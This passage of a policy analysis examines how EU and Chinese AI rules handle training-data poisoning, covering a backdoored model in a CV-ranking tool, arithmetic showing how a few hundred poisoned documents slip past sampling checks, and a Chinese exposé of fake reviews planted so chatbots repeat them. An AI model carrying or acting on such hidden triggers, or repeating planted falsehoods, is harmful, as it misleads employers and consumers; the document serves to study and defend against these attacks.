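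The company's checks could easily miss the backdoor. The fine-tuning data is clean, and the tool ranks ordinary CVs well because they do not contain the phrase. A hash check would not help, because the poison was already in the file the developer released. Fine-tuning might remove the backdoor, but the company could not count on it. The hidden command that Hu and colleagues planted survived several rounds of clean fine-tuning, although a bias in ranking CVs might not behave the same way.

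The model's developer has no duty under Article 15, because it supplied a model, not a high-risk system. Article 55 does not apply either, and the open-source exemption relieves the developer of most of the documentation. The main legal link between the two companies is Article 25(4), which requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The Omnibus version of this rule explicitly includes AI models and makes breaches punishable by fines. It exempts suppliers of open-source tools, but not developers of general-purpose models.

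This seems unlikely to work for a model that anyone can download without contacting the developer. A standard licence might count as a written agreement, but it probably would not describe how the developer screened its data. Even a detailed agreement could only require the developer to share what it knows, and the developer in this example does not know about the backdoor. The backdoor would therefore reach employers even if both companies fulfilled their duties.

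Supervision is split in the same way, so a national authority would oversee the recruitment tool and the AI Office would oversee the model. If a large developer built the same tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both and could trace a suspicious ranking back to the pre-training data.

For the small company, limiting the damage is probably more realistic than finding the backdoor. It could pass only the qualifications and work history from each CV to the ranking model, so that a trigger phrase is less likely to get through. It could also compare the rankings with those of a model from an unrelated developer and have a person review large disagreements. Neither measure requires the company to know the trigger, though the comparison could miss a backdoor if both models were trained on the same poisoned web data.

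## China's safety framework and training-data standards

China already has numerical pass marks for training data, and Europe's draft standard may or may not include them. China's pass marks mostly limit how much of the data can contain content that Chinese law or policy forbids, so a poisoned dataset could easily pass.

China's safety framework and training-data standards come from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which drafts cybersecurity standards for the national standards agency. In September 2024 it released the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a catalogue of AI risks with countermeasures for each. The framework is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a governance "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules. Several of those rules took effect as national standards on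 1 November 2025.

### Poisoning in the framework

Version 1.0 covers poisoning in a single entry on training data, alongside illegal, false and biased content, copyright infringement and a lack of varied sources. The entry adds that attackers may tamper with the data or inject errors. The effect it describes, a less accurate and less reliable model, fits availability poisoning better than a backdoor.

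A table at the end of the framework links each risk to its countermeasures, and this entry has five:

- protect intellectual property when selecting data and producing outputs (4.1.2 b)
- exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles (4.1.2 c)
- follow the rules on sensitive personal information and other protected data (4.1.2 d)
- use truthful, precise, objective and diverse data from legitimate sources, and filter out wrong or biased data (4.1.2 e)
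- obey the rules on cross-border data flows and export controls (4.1.2 f)

Only the fourth requirement is closely related to poisoning, and it treats poisoned data like any other bad data. A developer could follow all five and still train on a Wikipedia article that someone had edited just before the snapshot, because Wikipedia is a legitimate source and the edit might look accurate. Export controls are irrelevant to this problem.

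Some of the framework's more useful advice on poisoning is listed under other risks or under none. TC260 lists backdoor injection as a threat to models and recommends secure development standards to address it. It also warns that flaws in a foundation model spread to the products built on it. Finally, it recommends that companies be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, which would help if they discovered poisoning after an update.

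TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version kept the overall structure and added detail throughout. The main changes were a new class of risks to society and the environment, five grades of risk, and safety guidelines arranged by stage of an AI system's life instead of by who should follow them. None of these changes is specific to poisoning, though the risk grades could justify stricter data checks for a hospital's AI system than for a video game's.

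At least one of the five countermeasures, the advice to exclude sensitive data about weapons, is worded almost identically in versions 1.0 and 2.0. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, quotes this advice from version 2.0 and describes that version's discussion of catastrophic risks as deeper than before.

### Rules for data sources

The more detailed of the two main standards is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. TC260 prepared it with police and cybersecurity institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. It applies to anyone who provides a generative AI service to the public.

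Before collecting data from a source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection and exclude any source that fails.

An appendix lists 29 types of illegal and unhealthy content, but backdoor triggers are not among them. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting pornography and spreading false and harmful information. The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to other people's rights.

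The second sample could help against split-view poisoning, because it comes from the files the provider received. Providers must also treat content behind a list of links as data they collected themselves, so a company that downloads images from such a list needs its own collection records. But harmless-looking replacement images would pass both sampling checks, and neither standard requires a hash check.

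Assessors check source records by sampling at least 1,000 items from the data a provider collected itself and looking for details such as timestamps and origins. A provider may use purchased data only if it has a contract and the supplier has given commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting material. This requirement is firmer than the NSA's advice that suppliers should "ideally" give evidence of their filtering, but the supplier's commitments don't have to mention poisoning.

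The rules for annotators, the people who label training examples, also offer some protection against tampering by insiders. No one may both label and review data on the same task. At least one reviewer must approve each example meant to make the model's answers safer, while other labelled data needs only a sample check of each batch. A single dishonest annotator would therefore find it harder to corrupt safety training than ordinary training.

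### What the filtering checks would find

Providers must filter all their training data for illegal and unhealthy content. The appendix on assessment methods sets two tests for each type of data, such as text or images. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data using keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and at least 98% must pass.

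In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor. If an attacker placed that many in a collection of 250 million, one document in a million would be poisoned. A random sample of 4,000 documents would have about a 0.4% chance of including even one of them. Checkers would need to read about 690,000 documents to have an even chance of finding one.

The software check would cover 25 million documents, including about 25 of the poisoned ones. However, it screens for the listed types of content, and a document with a trigger phrase may contain none of them. Even if the software flagged all 25, they would make up only 0.0001% of the sample, and the pass mark allows 2% to fail.

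These are reasonable tests of whether a filter has removed common kinds of forbidden content. If 10% of a dataset were pornographic, a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly show it. But the tests can't work for data that does harm at one part in a million, even with a pass mark of 99.9%.

### Looking for backdoors and poisoned data

GB/T 45654 also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. It suggests fine-tuning or machine unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove something it has learned. Fine-tuning is more promising once a provider knows the trigger, because the provider can then train the model specifically to ignore it.

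Assessors look for a technical plan for finding and handling backdoors, and for records that the provider carried it out. The standard doesn't specify a backdoor test or a minimum success rate, so a provider that ran one weak scan and kept good records could meet the requirement. By contrast, the standard requires at least 90% of a model's answers to a set of test questions to be free of listed risks, and it requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

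The companion standard GB/T 45652-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), deals directly with poisoned data. It describes two attacks, one using large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data and the other using data with particular features. These correspond roughly to NIST's availability poisoning and its targeted or backdoor poisoning, respectively.

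The clause says that providers "should" check for poisoned data and repair or filter it. It uses the Chinese word for a recommendation (宜), where most clauses use the word for a requirement (应). Assessors look for evidence of these steps in the system logs, but the item is optional, so a provider can fail it and still comply. Providers must look for backdoors in the finished model, but they don't have to look for the poisoned data that might have caused them.

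Other clauses of the data standard are compulsory. Providers must log the web address of data from websites, attach source information to individual samples, and separate training data into labelled batches. Like the records in the UK Code, these would help a provider investigate a reported website, in this case by tracing the site's data to particular batches. Providers that fine-tune a model for a specialist field, such as medicine, must also identify and deal with fabricated or altered content in the fine-tuning data. This is probably the strongest requirement in either standard against deliberate tampering, and it applies where the dataset is small enough to inspect.

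Providers must also use several sources for each type of data, with each source contributing at least 1%. If every website counted as a separate source, a provider could use at most 100 websites for all its Chinese text. That would exclude an attacker's newly bought domain, but also nearly all of the web, so providers presumably group websites into larger sources. Using several sources then does little against a backdoor, because the poisoned documents are still in the data.

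The approach to poisoning seems to have changed between the draft and the final text. The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2024 draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, named poisoning as one of the main risks but offered only general measures such as monitoring and record-keeping. The final text dropped the list of risks, added the optional clause and the 1% minimum, and raised the number of samples that assessors check for source information from 100 to 1,000.

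### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are not automatically obliged to follow. The pressure to follow GB/T 45654 comes mostly from China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require providers of public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to its introduction, the standard is aimed mainly at these services and supports filing, testing and evaluation.

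A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China therefore has a strong reason to follow the standard, much as a European company would with a harmonised standard. The standard refers providers to GB/T 45652 for more detail on training data, so GB/T 45652 may also carry some weight in the process, although the poisoning clause remains optional.

Because the pressure to comply is linked to filing, it also doesn't extend to companies that provide no service to the public, such as one that trains a model for its own factory or one that only publishes model files for others to download. Problems in such a model would become relevant when another company used it in a public service and had to inspect it for backdoors.

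Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China. The backdoor inspection seems especially vulnerable to this pressure, because a provider in a hurry can inspect very little and still produce a record of the inspection.

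### Official warnings and the trade in false recommendations

China's Ministry of State Security, its intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, warned about polluted training data on 5 August 2025. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reported the ministry's claim that harmful outputs could increase by 11.2% if 0.01% of the training data were false text. Science and Technology Daily (2025) gave a second figure, a 7.2% increase if 0.001% were false. Both articles attributed the figures only to unnamed research.

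The most likely source of the ministry's figures is an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who added medical misinformation to a model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, poisoning 0.001% of the data increased harmful responses by 4.8%. The 0.001% matches one of the figures in the Chinese coverage but the 4.8% does not, so the ministry may have used a different result from the same study or another study. If the figures do come from this experiment, they concern medical misinformation and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, so they are a poor guide to AI in general.

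The ministry proposed supervising data sources more strictly under existing law, assessing risks and cleaning data. Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Zou, wanted new laws to make malicious poisoning a crime and hold developers, data suppliers and operators liable for negligent contamination.

In March 2026 the state broadcaster, CCTV, used its annual consumer-rights programme to expose companies that plant false material for chatbots to repeat. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider invented a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and other impossible features. The insider used software sold openly online to publish fake reviews and expert opinions. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several others were doing the same. Three-month subscriptions to such services cost between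 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), and one company told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year.

Chinese media call this "AI poisoning", but the speed suggests that the chatbots found the fake reviews by searching the web, because developers don't normally retrain a model within hours. GB/T 45654 defines training data as data used directly to train a model, so its sampling and filtering rules don't cover pages that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. Its closest requirement is to monitor model inputs for malicious content such as injected instructions. Both standards also apply to service providers, not to the people who sell the fake reviews.

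Global Times' *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026) reported that the authorities raised the subject again in April. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a covert trade that puts false data and backdoors into large models. The CCTV demonstration supports the claim about false data but did not involve a backdoor. China Media Project's account of the exposé mentions no fines or prosecutions.

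### Security or political control?

The Chinese approach can be read as an ordinary security policy. The standards describe recognisable attacks and require source records and backdoor inspections. The state-run magazine Beijing Review took this view of the ministry's 2025 warning, and Lan (2025), in *AI*, called data poisoning a new form of cyberattack. Consumers who buy a watch because of invented reviews are harmed, even if the government also has other aims for its campaign.

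Others see it as part of the Communist Party's control of information. China Media Project argues that officials have added "AI poisoning" to an older vocabulary of ideological threats, in which the state purifies a contaminated internet. Days before the CCTV programme, Miao Wei, a senior political adviser, warned in the Party's newspaper about "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase associated with hostile Western influence. In its 2026 article, the ministry accused hostile foreign forces of using the same techniques as sellers of fake reviews, according to *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* ("Solving AI data 'poisoning' is urgent"), a commentary by the Chinese outlet 数据猿. CSET notes that safety in the 2024 draft included censoring criticism of Party rule.

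The standards support both readings, but their numerical requirements mostly support the second. For filtering, providers must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each violation of socialist core values and 100 for each type of discrimination, and update it at least once a week. The standards set no comparable requirements for triggers or signs of tampering, and searching for poisoned data is optional.

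Some officials and experts would probably reject the distinction, since an enemy who plants separatist propaganda in training data is both a security threat and a political one. But they also apply the word "poisoning" to cases that may involve no tampering. Zhang's example of a malicious campaign was foreign models generating separatist content about Tibet. A model could generate such content after training on ordinary foreign news and books. A provider that adopted this definition could spend most of its effort removing honest text that the government dislikes, and miss a bland product review containing an attacker's trigger phrase.
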